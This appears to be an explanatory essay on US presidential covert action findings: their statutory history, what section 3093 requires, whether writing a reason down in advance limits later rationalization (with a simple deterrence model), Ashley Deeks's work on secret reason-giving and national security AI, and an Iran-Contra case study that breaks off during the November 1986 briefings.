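# Written covert action findings and whether recording a secret reason in advance limits later rationalization

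## What a covert action finding is and when it had to be written

A covert action finding is a document in which the US president determines that a secret operation abroad is important to national security. Federal agencies may not spend money on such an operation until the president has issued a finding. Except in emergencies, the president must write and sign the finding before the operation begins, and must then report it to members of Congress. They are usually the only people outside the executive branch who learn of it.

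Such a rule might do more than establish who gave an order. Someone who must write down a justification before the results are known may find it harder to produce a better-sounding one afterwards. If so, other organizations that defend their decisions by citing information outsiders cannot see, including AI companies, could adopt a similar rule. Congress had a narrower concern when it made the rule, however, and took almost seventeen years to go from requiring findings to requiring that they be written.

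### The basic terms

Congress adopted the present definition of covert action in 1991, and it appears in section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. A covert action is a US government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or publicly acknowledged. Older documents use the term "special activity" for much the same thing. The definition excludes work whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional diplomacy, military activity and law enforcement, and routine support for other agencies' open work abroad. A Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer who secretly pays a foreign newspaper to turn its readers against their government is therefore engaged in covert action, but an officer who pays an informant for that government's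 plans is not.

The president can change or extend an operation under an existing finding by approving a Memorandum of Notification, or MON. If an operation is especially sensitive, the president may inform only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees.

A contemporaneous record is a document made at the time of a decision, before its results are known. By contrast, a retroactive finding is one the president signs after the action it is supposed to authorize has begun or ended.

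### Deniability before 1974

For the CIA's first 27 years, no statute required the president to approve covert operations. The National Security Act of 1947 created the agency without mentioning such operations, but it allowed the National Security Council (NSC), the president's senior committee on foreign and defense policy, to give the agency other duties related to intelligence. At its first meeting, in December 1947, the council issued a top secret directive authorizing the CIA to conduct covert operations.

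Most of what is known about how approval worked after that comes from the Senate committee that Frank Church of Idaho chaired in the mid-1970s. According to the Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, a chapter of its report on assassination plots, few formal procedures existed before 1955. From that year, an NSC subcommittee of four officials, the Special Group, authorized CIA operations. The president did not sit on it, and its chairman usually decided which projects needed the president's attention. The group later became the 303 Committee and then, in 1970, the 40 Committee. An internal CIA memorandum of 1967 described the procedures of 1955 to 1963 as "somewhat cloudy". Presidents could also bypass the procedures, as Richard Nixon did in 1970 when he told CIA officials not to consult the 40 Committee about the effort to keep Salvador Allende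 from becoming president of Chile.

Much of this vagueness was deliberate. Under the doctrine of plausible denial, planners arranged an operation so that the United States could credibly disown it if it was exposed. The Church Committee found that officials had stretched the doctrine until it also hid the decisions of the president and senior staff. The Special Group and its successors served as "circuit breakers" that kept covert action out of the Oval Office. Subordinates withheld information so that their superiors could deny an operation, and both spoke in euphemisms. The committee saw that a president could use such language to hint at an operation he wanted without ordering it, but he could also miss a hint from below and remain ignorant of an operation that his staff believed they had told him about.

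These habits made it hard for the committee to establish who had authorized plots against foreign leaders. For *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), it gathered more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from over 75 witnesses. It concluded that US officials had initiated plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, and that accountability was so weak that the plots could have gone ahead without express authorization. To assess whether presidents had approved them, the committee had to rely on what people said they had understood or assumed. Robert Johnson, an NSC staff member, testified that he had understood President Eisenhower to order Lumumba's assassination at a council meeting. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, testified that he had assumed the agency's director, Allen Dulles, told the president about the early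 Castro plots. Richard Helms, who later held Bissell's post, testified that there had been no direct order and explained why he had not informed administration officials.

Missing documents were only part of the problem. The Church Committee found more documents from the time than it had expected. For one disputed meeting, on August 10, 1962, it had the minutes and two memoranda written within four days. But no document recorded a presidential order to kill Castro or Lumumba, and where papers existed, the committee found that communications between the CIA and senior officials were often "convoluted and imprecise". The committee said that resolving the conflicts in the evidence might matter less than correcting the system that had produced them.

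### From "finds" to "in writing"

Congress had made a start on December 30, 1974, eleven months before the committee published its report, by adding a section to the Foreign Assistance Act. The section became known as the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, after its sponsors, Senator Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan. It barred the CIA from spending appropriated funds on operations in foreign countries, apart from those intended solely to obtain intelligence, "unless and until the President finds" each one important to national security. The noun "finding" comes from the verb in that clause. The president also had to report a description of each operation and its scope to the appropriate committees of Congress "in a timely fashion".

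This reversed the logic of the circuit breaker, since an operation was now lawful only if the president had personally decided on it. But the amendment did not require anyone to write anything down. A president who made the determination aloud in a meeting, and whose staff then briefed the committees, would have complied with its text. The amendment also applied only to the CIA, and did not apply during a declared war or military operations under the War Powers Resolution.

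The next statute, the 1980 Act, dealt with who should be told of a finding. The Senate Intelligence Committee explained the reasoning in its report on the bill, *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980). Under Hughes-Ryan, as many as eight committees had received reports (the document also gives the number as seven). The Act cut them to two, the House and Senate intelligence committees, and made notice before the operation the normal rule. A president who judged it essential because of extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests could limit prior notice to the Gang of Eight. A president who gave no prior notice had to inform the two committees in a timely fashion and state the reasons. Neither committee gained a veto. The Senate committee noted that the bill did not change what Hughes-Ryan required of the finding itself.

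Neither the 1974 statute nor the 1980 one expressly required a written finding, although people often mistakenly trace the requirement to one or the other. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988), a report on a later reform bill, provides the clearest confirmation. It lists "the absence of an explicit provision for written presidential findings" among the gaps and ambiguities in existing law.

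By then presidents had imposed the duty on their own staff by secret order. On January 18, 1985, Ronald Reagan approved National Security Decision Directive 159 (NSDD 159), which his national security adviser circulated under the title *Covert Action Policy Approval and Coordination Procedures* (1985). It required the president to "approve all covert action Findings in writing". Draft findings went first to a group of deputies and then to a cabinet-level group. Each group normally had at least four working days to review them, and any dissent went to the president along with the recommendation. The directive also defined the MON, which an agency needed for a substantial change in methods, resources or risk, but could not use to go beyond the finding's limits, alter its objectives or add a country.

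NSDD 159 required the president to put findings in writing but kept the number of readers as small as possible. The NSC staff held the original, and the director of central intelligence, then the head of the CIA, received one record copy. The White House authorized no other copies and told officials to create only the "absolute minimum number of documents and files" for each operation. Instead of the finding, Congress got an oral briefing from an "advisory", an undated, unsigned paper. A finding stayed valid until someone formally cancelled it, even though the cabinet-level group had to review every program once a year.

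The secret sale of arms to Iran, which became public in November 1986, showed how little this order bound anyone. Donald Regan, the president's chief of staff, told the Senate Intelligence Committee's preliminary inquiry that he did not know of the directive in force when the president approved the sales. In July 1987 the committee sent the White House a list of proposed rules, and many of them went into NSDD 286, a replacement directive issued that year.

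The new directive required a signed, written finding before an operation in all but the rarest cases. If there was too little time, someone had to record the president's oral authorization when he gave it, and a written finding had to reach him for signature within two working days. No finding could authorize an activity retroactively. Each finding and MON had to come with a statement of the actions authorized, the resources needed, the agencies taking part and the risks. Congress would receive a copy of the signed finding and the statement instead of the undated advisory.

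Under NSDD 159, a finding had stayed in force by default. NSDD 286 still required the cabinet-level group to review each operation at least once a year, but a finding now lapsed unless the president approved its continuation in writing, or directed otherwise, within 30 days of the review. Its drafters also wrote that, to the extent possible, the government should run such operations only when confident that the American public would find them sensible if they came to light.

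The Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out in January 1988 that another president could change a directive without warning. By 13 votes to 2, it approved a bill, S. 1721, to put the main rules into statute. The administration accepted nearly all of the bill, including the requirement for written findings. The committee reported that the one remaining objection was to a requirement that the president notify members of Congress within 48 hours of approving any covert action. Charles Cooper, an assistant attorney general, testified that a fixed deadline would infringe the president's constitutional power over extremely sensitive operations. The committee replied that Congress has to fund covert actions and live with their consequences, and cannot do its constitutional work if the executive conceals them from it.

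S. 1721 did not become law. Congress passed another version in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it, chiefly because it would have counted a US request that a foreign government or private person carry out a covert action as a covert action itself. Congress dropped that clause and left the timing of delayed notice open. Bush signed the revised version on August 14, 1991, and from then on written findings were required by statute.

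### What the statute requires now

Section 3093 of the U.S. Code begins with the decision itself. The president must determine that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security, and must set out that determination in a finding. The finding has to meet five conditions:

- It must be in writing. If the country has to act immediately and there is no time to prepare a finding, someone must still make a written record of the president's decision at the time, and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.
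- It may not authorize or sanction a covert action, or any part of one, that has already occurred. The only exception is for action taken in an emergency under the 48-hour rule.
- It must name every department, agency or other government entity that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. Personnel from outside the CIA must work under the CIA's rules or under written rules of their own agency.
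- It must state whether the government expects to use a third party beyond its control, such as a foreign state or a private company, to pay for the action or take a significant part in it.
- It may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute.

The 48-hour rule gives the president two days to turn a written record of a decision into a proper finding, but the record itself must exist from the moment of decision. The rule does not set a deadline for telling Congress. The 1988 bill, S. 1721, had 48-hour limits for both writing the finding and telling Congress, but only the limit on writing survived into the 1991 Act. The Act also added an exception to the ban on retroactive approval. S. 1721 had no such exception, even though a finding written a day after an emergency decision will often cover steps already taken.

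A finding must name each participating US agency, but for third parties it need only state whether the president contemplates using one. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1988 bill had a parallel clause, and the committee explained that the intelligence committees would obtain the third parties' identities separately. The clause was meant to make the president specifically approve the use of foreign states or private parties outside normal government controls.

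Separate provisions require the president to report a finding in writing to the two intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests, the president may instead report it to the Gang of Eight and any other congressional leaders the president chooses to include. If the president gives no prior notice, he or she must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and state the reasons for the delay. In every case, the chairman of each committee must receive a copy of the signed finding.

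Amendments in October 2010 added several of the written duties toward Congress. Since then, a president who restricts a finding to the Gang of Eight has had to explain why in writing. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all members of both committees or submit a new statement of why the restriction remains essential, which starts another 180 days. Committee members outside the group must receive notice of the restricted finding and a general description of it. The president must also keep a record of which members received each finding and when.

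The 2010 amendments tightened the rules on changes too. Notice of a significant change in an operation, or of a significant undertaking under an existing finding, must now be in writing. To judge whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider whether it:

- carries a serious risk to life;
- needs wider authority;
- costs a great deal;
- requires notice under the separate rules on intelligence funding;
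- could expose intelligence sources or methods;
- could seriously damage diplomatic relations if it leaked.

The MON is the usual vehicle for such changes, but the term does not appear in the section. It comes from the presidential directives.

Few later amendments have changed the substance of the law. In 2014 Congress added a requirement that the president prepare, for each type of activity in a covert action, a written plan for responding if that activity becomes public without authorization. The changes of 2002, 2004, 2019 and 2023 updated titles, margins and a single word. The U.S. Code copy of the section that the Government Publishing Office certified in April 2026 shows no amendment later than December 2023. Published editions can lag behind new laws, so the copy does not rule out a change in the intelligence authorization that Congress enacted in December 2025 as part of the *National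 Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes no amendment to section 3093 in the bill's first seven titles, which contain its main provisions on the intelligence agencies.

### Why Congress wanted findings in writing

The Senate Intelligence Committee explained in its 1988 report that the writing requirement was meant to stop a president's subordinate from later claiming oral authorization on the strength of an "undocumented assertion" alone. In a July 1987 letter to the White House, the committee had described the aim more broadly, as accountability and "unambiguous direction" for people inside the executive branch. Both aims concern the chain of command, where the Church Committee had been unable to trace who authorized operations. A signed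 finding lets investigators check whether an operation was authorized, and it lets officers in the field know whether they have been given an order or only a hint.

The ban on retroactive findings had a similar basis. In commercial law, a principal can ratify what an agent has already done, with the same effect as if the principal had agreed from the start. The congressional committees that investigated the Iran affair rejected that model for covert action in a recommendation that the 1988 report reproduces. A finding exists to ensure that the president approves an operation before it begins, so later approval cannot serve that purpose.

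In explaining the writing requirement, the committee did not argue that a written finding would keep presidents honest about their own reasons. The stated reason is the one in the record, and the operative reason is the one that moved the decision maker. The two can already differ on the day of signing. Later rationalization means giving a reason afterward that did not motivate the decision when it was made. A signed finding is good evidence that the president approved an operation and of the purpose the president was willing to put on paper, but it is much weaker evidence of why the president wanted the operation.

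When the Senate Intelligence Committee did address the quality of presidential judgment, it relied on notice to Congress. It argued that a president who sends troops abroad must expect to defend the decision in public, while one who chooses covert action with a small circle of advisers does not, which increases the danger of miscalculation. Telling a few experienced legislators would restore some of that pressure. In this argument, the restraint comes from someone outside the deciding group who receives the record and can act on it.

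Congress never explicitly required a finding to give reasons for the operation itself. The president must record a determination that the action is necessary and important, but section 3093 does not require the finding to include the evidence, the alternatives considered or the grounds for expecting success. In 1988 the committee expected to obtain an analysis of whether each operation was necessary to foreign policy through its routine oversight rather than from the finding. The law explicitly requires reasons only for secrecy, such as why the president gave no prior notice or why only eight members may see the finding. The Senate Intelligence Committee had explained in 1980 that a statement of reasons for withholding notice would let the oversight committees judge whether the president's grounds were valid.

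## Why writing a reason down first might limit later excuses

Congress required written findings so that investigators could trace an order to the president. Whether a written reason also stops a president from changing the story later depends on much more than the writing.

Suppose a president secretly funds a foreign broadcaster because advisers expect its programs to swing an election in April. The favored party loses. The president then tells the intelligence committees that the election was never the point, and that the money was for building up independent journalism. A finding will stand in the way of this story only if six conditions hold:

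1. The president signs the record before anyone knows the outcome. After the vote, an author can pick whichever reason best fits the result.
2. The record states the operative reason. If the finding gave independent journalism as the purpose from the start, because that would look better in a leak, the later story agrees with it.
3. The stated reason is specific enough to contradict other accounts. "To help the opposition win in April" rules out the journalism story, while "to support democratic forces" fits it comfortably.
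4. The record survives. Nobody can check a story against a paper that someone has destroyed, as President Reagan's national security adviser destroyed one of the findings on the Iran arms sales.
5. A reader compares the record with what the president says later. If the finding stays in a safe, or goes only to people who helped write it, nobody independent will notice the change.
6. A mismatch costs the author something. A president who can shrug off the discovery has no reason to avoid it.

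Most of these failures leave the finding useless as a check. A false reason does more harm, because the finding becomes evidence for the false account. An investigator who trusts documents written at the time will be surer of the wrong answer than if there had been no finding.

The rules on findings meet some of these conditions. The ban on retroactive findings addresses timing. NSDD 286, the White House's 1987 directive, also made a finding harder to lose than it had been under NSDD 159. The NSC's executive secretary kept the record copy, and every member of the cabinet-level group received a copy of the signed finding and a memorandum recording the president's decision. But no rule can ensure that the stated reason is the one the president acted on, because nobody else can observe the president's motives.

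### The four jobs of a finding

A finding can authorize an operation, assign responsibility for it, record a reason and give notice to people outside the executive branch. A signed finding can do the first two while recording almost no reason, which is easy to overlook because one document can do all four.

A finding could consist of a single sentence stating that the president determines that CIA support for broadcasting in a certain country is necessary to US foreign policy and important to national security. Once the president signed it, the CIA officer in charge would have an order, and a later investigator could establish who gave it. The committees would also know about the operation if they received a copy, but neither they, the officer, nor the investigator would know why the president wanted it.

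Other documents may contain fuller reasons. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks describes a supporting document that the CIA prepares with each finding. One of its four sections sets out "precisely the foreign policy objective(s) to be achieved". Deeks regards this as close to a statement of why the government is acting, but she found it unclear whether Congress receives the document. An objective is also a limited reason. Someone who reads "Influence the April election" learns what the money is for, but not why the president expected the broadcasts to work or what else the president considered.

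In a later article, *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) argues that the signature makes the president directly accountable for the decision, while notice lets a few people outside the executive branch offer a "reality check" on the need for secrecy and the risks of exposure. She also argues that having to attest that an operation is necessary helps ensure that officials have considered the alternatives. That last claim is less secure, because a president can attest to necessity without naming any alternatives.

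The article also proposes a similar law for the riskiest military and intelligence uses of AI. The president would sign an "AI Determination" that describes the tool, names the agencies that may use it, and concludes that its use is necessary, lawful and worth the risk. The document would authorize the use and assign responsibility for it, and Congress would receive notice soon afterwards. It would require slightly more reasoning than a covert action finding, since the president would have to compare benefits with risks, but it would need to include only a brief description and the conclusions.

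### When a record deters a false account

A small model shows how the conditions work together. It is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers, and comes from no published study. A record deters a false later account when

s × r × m × L > G

where

- s is the chance that the record survives;
- r is the chance that a reader sees it, if it survives;
- m is the chance that it contradicts the false account, if a reader sees it;
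- L is what the author loses if caught;
- G is what the author gains by giving the false account.

Let s = 0.9, r = 0.5, L = 10 and G = 2. If the finding is vague and m = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.9. That is less than the gain of 2, so the false account is worth giving. If the finding is specific and m = 0.8, the expected loss rises to 3.6 and the false account is no longer worth giving. The expected loss equals the gain when m is about 0.44.

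With these numbers, better storage and wider circulation cannot make a vague record deter a false account. Even if the finding were certain to survive and a reader were certain to see it, an m of 0.2 would give an expected loss of 2, which only equals the gain. With the specific finding, the chance of a reader seeing it could fall from 0.5 to about 0.28 before the gain from a false account exceeded the expected loss.

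The model assumes that the president wrote the record before the outcome and gave the actual reason for the decision. If the record already contains the false account, m is zero and nothing deters anyone from using that account. The model also treats m as fixed, although the person who may later want an excuse helps draft the record and can keep its wording vague. It applies only to people who know that their account is false. Someone who sincerely misremembers is not weighing gains against losses, though a specific record might still correct them.

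### The case that secret reasons discipline officials

Scholars had mostly discussed giving reasons as a public duty of judges writing opinions and agencies writing rules. Deeks argues that giving reasons in secret also does some good. She accepts that public reasons are almost always better, but she compares secret reasons with no reasons. In her view, secret reasons improve decisions, help subordinates carry them out, constrain the decision maker, make the decision more legitimate and provide some accountability.

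The argument about constraint is the most relevant to later excuses. Deeks draws on the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who holds that anyone who gives a general reason for one decision commits to deciding similar cases the same way. She imagines the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff giving secret reasons for releasing a well-known detainee. Officials in several agencies would know those reasons, and would object or demand an explanation if he gave opposite ones in a similar case. This directly constrains the chairman's next decision, not his later account of the first one. But the same colleagues could notice if he changed that account.

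Her example from covert action law is narrower. A president who limits or delays notice to Congress must give reasons, so the president's staff have to spend time working out credible ones. NSDD 286 was stricter. If the president delayed notice for more than two working days, the grounds had to be in writing, and the cabinet-level group had to re-evaluate them at least every ten days. Both requirements cover only the reasons for secrecy.

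Much of Deeks's argument depends on secret documents having more audiences than outsiders suppose. Superiors, subordinates and rival agencies see them. Later administrations can find them in the archives, and allied governments sometimes hear the reasons too. Officials also consider the public, since a document may leak or be declassified after 25 years. One former CIA lawyer said that his reviews of covert programs included a "Washington Post test" of how the American public would react if the information leaked. Deeks thinks officials from other agencies are often the hardest to satisfy, because they know the facts and may want to find fault with a rival.

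Few of these people are the kind of reader on whom the argument depends. Officials from other agencies often belong to the deciding group, and a later administration arrives too late to do its predecessor much harm. Deeks acknowledges that many of these officials cannot overturn a decision, but says they can withhold support or respect, or carry it out slowly. In the model, r may be high inside the executive branch while L stays low, especially for a president. She quotes George W. Bush telling the journalist Bob Woodward, "I don't feel like I owe anybody an explanation." Congress can impose larger penalties because it controls the money, but far fewer people there see the papers.

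Deeks also argues that giving a reason improves a decision even with no audience, because it forces an official to slow down and consider more information. That may well be right, but an official who decides carefully can still describe the decision dishonestly a year later. Her evidence is also mostly indirect, drawn from declassified documents, leaks and the accounts of former officials. She concedes that the public can do little to test official assurances that secret reasoning is rigorous.

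In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Deeks extends the argument to AI systems that even their designers struggle to understand. Her earlier Just Security essay of the same title describes the basic worry that secrecy already makes it hard to confirm that officials are justifying their decisions, and that opaque systems make it harder.

In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview about the book, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein observed that human explanations are often false too, sometimes without the speaker knowing it. Deeks answered that Congress can summon a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions until it gets closer to the truth. She added that officials who expect to be questioned have an incentive to make sure in advance that they have an explanation. Her answer relies more on the questioner than on the document. Persistent questioning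 can sometimes reveal that a finding's stated reason was never the actual reason, which no one could learn from the finding alone.

### Writing for the file

Skeptics reply that officials choose written reasons that will look good. Legal realists, who hold that politics drives most legal decisions, call official reasons "window-dressing". Deeks grants that the objection has more force in secret, where fewer people have any interest in challenging a weak justification. An administration may recite phrases from the statute, or give a credible reason that was not its real one. Some reason-giving requirements are also very easy to meet. An official who classifies a document must give a reason, but can do so by citing a category such as "section 1.4(b)", which Deeks calls "multiple choice" reason-giving.

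Decisions by committee create a different problem. Since the first Bush administration, lawyers from several agencies have met to review covert action proposals. According to scholars whom Deeks cites, they sometimes agree that a program is lawful without agreeing why. Rebecca Ingber, one of those scholars, calls the result the "lowest common denominator", the simplest statement that everyone can accept. The group may then have no single operative reason to record, and the wording it agrees on will be too general to contradict many later excuses.

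Officials may record less honest reasons when they think someone will read them. Deeks expects officials who foresee exposure to write careful, defensible reasons, and those who feel sure of secrecy to be more casual. But a defensible reason need not be the true one, and some laboratory work on accountability suggests that people who know their audience's views shift their reasons toward those views.

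Officials can also avoid writing anything down. Deeks notes that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained the Obama administration's targeted-killing policy by requesting the document. If the policy had stayed informal, there would have been no document to request. Officials can also give a reason aloud when writing it down might insult an ally.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, has similar doubts about AI. Deeks wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions, but Patel warns that such explanations could be boilerplate. She also questions whether members of Congress have the expertise to judge what they receive. She also objects that notice rules modeled on covert action assume separate, identifiable actions, while a battlefield AI system may run around the clock. If there is no distinct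 moment of decision, it is hard to say when the reason should have been written down.

### When a written reason protects a bad decision

Writing reasons down can also commit officials to bad ones. Deeks accepts that poor reasons set bad precedents, and that secret ones are harder to correct because no outsiders are pressing for it. Her example is a set of Justice Department memoranda that approved harsh interrogation methods after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Other officials relied on them for several years. In 2004 Jack Goldsmith, who then ran the office that had issued them, decided to rescind them, and he later criticized their "unusual lack of care and sobriety". The memoranda had given interrogators legal cover, but because the argument was in writing, Goldsmith could examine and reject it.

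Schauer cautions that people who give general reasons commit themselves on future cases whose details they cannot yet know. A president who would lose face by abandoning a written reason may continue an operation after the facts have changed. In the model, a large L deters false accounts, but it also deters honest changes of mind if readers punish every departure from the record.

The finding system has a partial remedy, the MON. Under NSDD 286, the president needed one to modify a finding "in light of changed circumstances or passage of time". A president who now wants to fund the broadcaster to support independent journalism can say so in a new, separately dated document, without pretending that this was the purpose before the election. This helps only if readers treat an openly dated change of reason more leniently than a rewritten account of the original decision.

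## Iran-Contra: what the findings recorded and what became of them

Ronald Reagan signed three findings on secret arms sales to Iran between December 5, 1985, and January 17, 1986. The first described an effort to free American hostages, and his national security adviser tore it up after the sales became public. The last, which survived, listed a more moderate Iranian government as the first goal and the hostages' release as the third. Officials also left drafts, diaries, meeting notes and electronic messages, so historians can compare the reasons in the findings with what the same people wrote privately and said afterwards.

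Three inquiries produced most of the evidence. The Tower Board, which Reagan appointed, reported in February 1987. House and Senate select committees published a joint report, *Iran-Contra Affair*, later that year. Independent Counsel Lawrence Walsh, who led the criminal investigation, examined Reagan's conduct in *President Reagan*, a chapter of his final report.

### A shipment without a finding

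In mid-1985, groups with ties to Iran were holding seven Americans in Lebanon. Reagan's announced policy was not to reward hostage takers or sell arms to countries that sponsored terrorism. According to the Independent Counsel, he nevertheless approved an Israeli plan to send Iran, in August and September, 504 American-made TOW antitank missiles that the United States would later replace. One hostage, Benjamin Weir, came home in September.

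In November, Israel tried to send HAWK antiaircraft missiles as well, but its transport arrangements failed. Its government asked for help from Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, who was with the president at a summit in Geneva. McFarlane asked Oliver North, a Marine officer on the NSC staff, to help, and North brought in the CIA. An airline secretly owned by the CIA flew 18 HAWKs to Iran on November 24 and 25, but the Iranians rejected them.

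Reagan had not signed a finding for any of this, although Hughes-Ryan required one and his own NSDD 159 required it to be in writing. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, had the agency's top lawyer, Stanley Sporkin, draft one that would "cover retroactively" the airline's part in the flight. Joy Yanagida, a White House lawyer, recounted this in a July 1987 memorandum in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* folder.

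### The December finding

No signed copy of the first finding exists, so any study of its wording has to rely on the CIA's draft of November 26. The National Security Archive's *The Iran-Contra Affair 20 Years On* (2006) reproduces it. The draft's scope line reads "Hostage Rescue - Middle East". The draft authorized the CIA to help "private parties in their attempt to obtain the release of Americans", declared that "all prior actions" by US officials in support of the effort "are hereby ratified", and put off telling Congress.

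CIA Director William Casey recommended that Reagan sign the finding, and McMahon pressed the White House about it for days. John Poindexter, who had just succeeded McFarlane, took it to Reagan's daily security briefing on December 5, and Reagan signed it. Poindexter testified that he had skipped the usual staff review. He made no copies, although NSDD 159 entitled the CIA director to one. McMahon knew of no other finding that the White House had treated this way.

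The single original went into an office safe, which according to *Iran-Contra Affair* belonged to Paul Thompson, the NSC's general counsel and Poindexter's military assistant. *Paul B. Thompson*, another chapter of Walsh's report, says that Poindexter first kept the finding in his own office, then gave it to Thompson in January in an envelope with the two later findings.

Very few people knew that the December finding existed. Reagan wrote in his diary that day that only a few people were in on the effort to free the hostages, and that he "won't even write in this diary what we're up to". Poindexter telephoned Secretary of State George Shultz about Iran the same day without mentioning the finding. On December 7, Reagan met Shultz, McMahon, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and others to argue about further sales. McMahon had been pressing for the finding all week, yet he and Weinberger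 recalled that neither the finding nor the HAWK shipment came up.

Although officials wrote the December finding after the event to give the CIA legal cover, it was blunter about the hostages than the finding that replaced it. One likely explanation is that the CIA's lawyers wanted to cover what the agency had done and did not yet have a public story to protect. They may also have been blunt because they knew little about the operation. Yanagida pointed out that the officials who briefed Sporkin knew only about the CIA's last-minute part in the flight, and so "surmised this was solely an arms for hostage deal". Sporkin's draft did not mention Israel, which had supplied the missiles.

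### The January findings

On January 2, 1986, an Israeli official, Amiram Nir, brought a new plan to Washington. Israel would send Iran 500 TOW missiles, all five remaining American hostages would go free, and another 3,500 missiles would follow. If the hostages stayed captive, the shipments would stop and Israel would bear the loss. Poindexter realized that the plan needed a new finding. He wrote in his notes, "Covert Finding - already pregnant for 500", and later testified that the number referred to the TOWs Israel had shipped in 1985 without a finding.

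*Iran-Contra Affair* traces the new finding through three drafts. A CIA staff lawyer who did not know about the December finding wrote the first, which authorized arms for Iran and included the standard instruction to inform the intelligence committees. Sporkin bracketed that instruction and wrote above it an instruction not to inform Congress, so that Reagan would have to choose. North then produced a version that kept only the second instruction. None of the drafts mentioned the hostages.

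The omission of the hostages bothered Sporkin, who raised it with Casey and North at Casey's home on January 5. By Sporkin's account, North said that the State Department did not want the hostages mentioned because the finding would then resemble a trade of arms for hostages and would not "look right". Sporkin replied that their release was a "very important element" and belonged in the text, and Casey agreed. Without Sporkin's objection, the finding might not have mentioned the hostages.

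Poindexter showed Reagan the draft the next morning, intending only to discuss it, but Reagan read and signed it, not realizing it was a proposal. When his senior advisers debated the plan on January 7, Shultz and Weinberger objected strenuously, and nobody told Shultz that the president had already signed the draft. On January 17, Reagan signed the final version, which differed from the draft only by the words "third parties". Poindexter briefed him aloud from a covering memorandum, which Reagan did not read. Since one signature was a mistake and the other followed an oral summary, neither is good evidence that Reagan had weighed the order of the purposes.

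The Associated Press' *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale* prints the whole document, which differs considerably from the November 26 draft written seven weeks earlier.

| | CIA draft of the December finding | Finding of January 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Release of American hostages | A more moderate government in Iran; intelligence about Iran's intentions; release of the hostages and prevention of more terrorism |
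| Partners | "Private parties" | Friendly foreign intelligence services, other countries and "third parties" |
| Earlier US actions | Ratifies them | Does not mention them |
| Congress | Defers notice | Orders the CIA director not to report until the president directs otherwise |

No clause in the January finding approves anything that had already happened, although the Associated Press reported in its introduction that the finding "retroactively authorized the sale of weapons to Iran". Reagan declared that "the following operation" was important to national security, and the passage on arms describes what the government "will act" to do. Arms had certainly gone to Iran before January 17, and Poindexter's note suggests that he had the earlier TOWs in mind when he asked for a new finding. But the ratifying clause was in the December finding.

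### A fuller reason or a more presentable one

Poindexter testified that he had never been happy with the December finding. He called it narrow and said it had not gone through full staff review and did not represent all of the administration's thinking. On this view, the January finding corrected an incomplete record.

There is evidence for his view. The National Security Archive holds a draft directive that McFarlane circulated in June 1985, before the first missile shipment. It proposed letting Iran receive limited arms to rebuild American influence there and keep the Soviet Union out. Reagan's diary for December 7 describes a plan that could return the hostages and also "help some officials in Iran who want better relationship with us". The strategic purpose therefore existed before January and was not invented then to make a hostage deal look better.

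In the papers closest to the January decision, however, the hostages come first. A CIA memorandum of January 13 updated Casey on the "TOW for Hostage deal". North wrote, "Try to get results by State of Union", hoping the hostages would be free by then. On the day he signed the final version of the finding, Reagan wrote in his diary that he had approved "our effort to get our 5 hostages out of Lebanon". The entry mentions the missiles but not a moderate government or intelligence.

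The conditions for stopping the sales are more revealing than the list of purposes. According to the finding, support would end if the Iranians abandoned their goal of moderating their government and used the arms for something else. Under the covering memorandum, which explained how the deal would work, transfers would instead stop unless all the hostages were free after the first 1,000 missiles. An official who cared mainly about Iran's politics would have had little reason to stop at that point. Poindexter gave Reagan both documents at the same briefing.

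The administration did not keep to the memorandum's test either. Iran received 1,000 TOWs in February 1986, and the United States sent HAWK parts in May and August, although David Jacobsen, one of the hostages, remained captive until November. The later shipments might mean that officials valued the strategic purpose partly for its own sake. They might equally mean that officials hoped another delivery would free the remaining captives, or that some officials had come to depend on the money.

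The finding omitted one purpose of the sales, which was to raise money for other secret operations. North and Nir had discussed using the profits this way in early January, and in his notes for January 9 North set aside $2.5 million of the first $10 million for "Ops". He left this plan out of his draft memorandum to the president. Some of the profits later went to the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, whom Congress had barred the administration from arming. The Independent Counsel estimated the contras' share at about $4 million. Reagan denied knowing that they received this money, and Walsh could not prove otherwise, so the finding may have stated the president's purposes accurately but omitted one held by North, who was running the operation.

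On balance, the January text was fuller and more presentable. It added a purpose that some officials sincerely held, but gave it more prominence than the working papers support. It also listed three purposes with little indication of which would have been enough on its own. Anyone defending the sales later could emphasize the first purpose without contradicting the finding.

### The false account of November 1986

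On November 3, 1986, a Lebanese publication revealed that the United States had been selling arms to Iran. The White House first refused to comment, then began to explain. On November 10, Poindexter briefed Reagan and his senior advisers on the sales, beginning his account with the January 17 finding. According to several attendees' notes, he said the United States had learned of an Israeli shipment of 500 TOWs only after the fact. He left out the HAWKs and the December finding, and neither Reagan nor anyone else corrected him.

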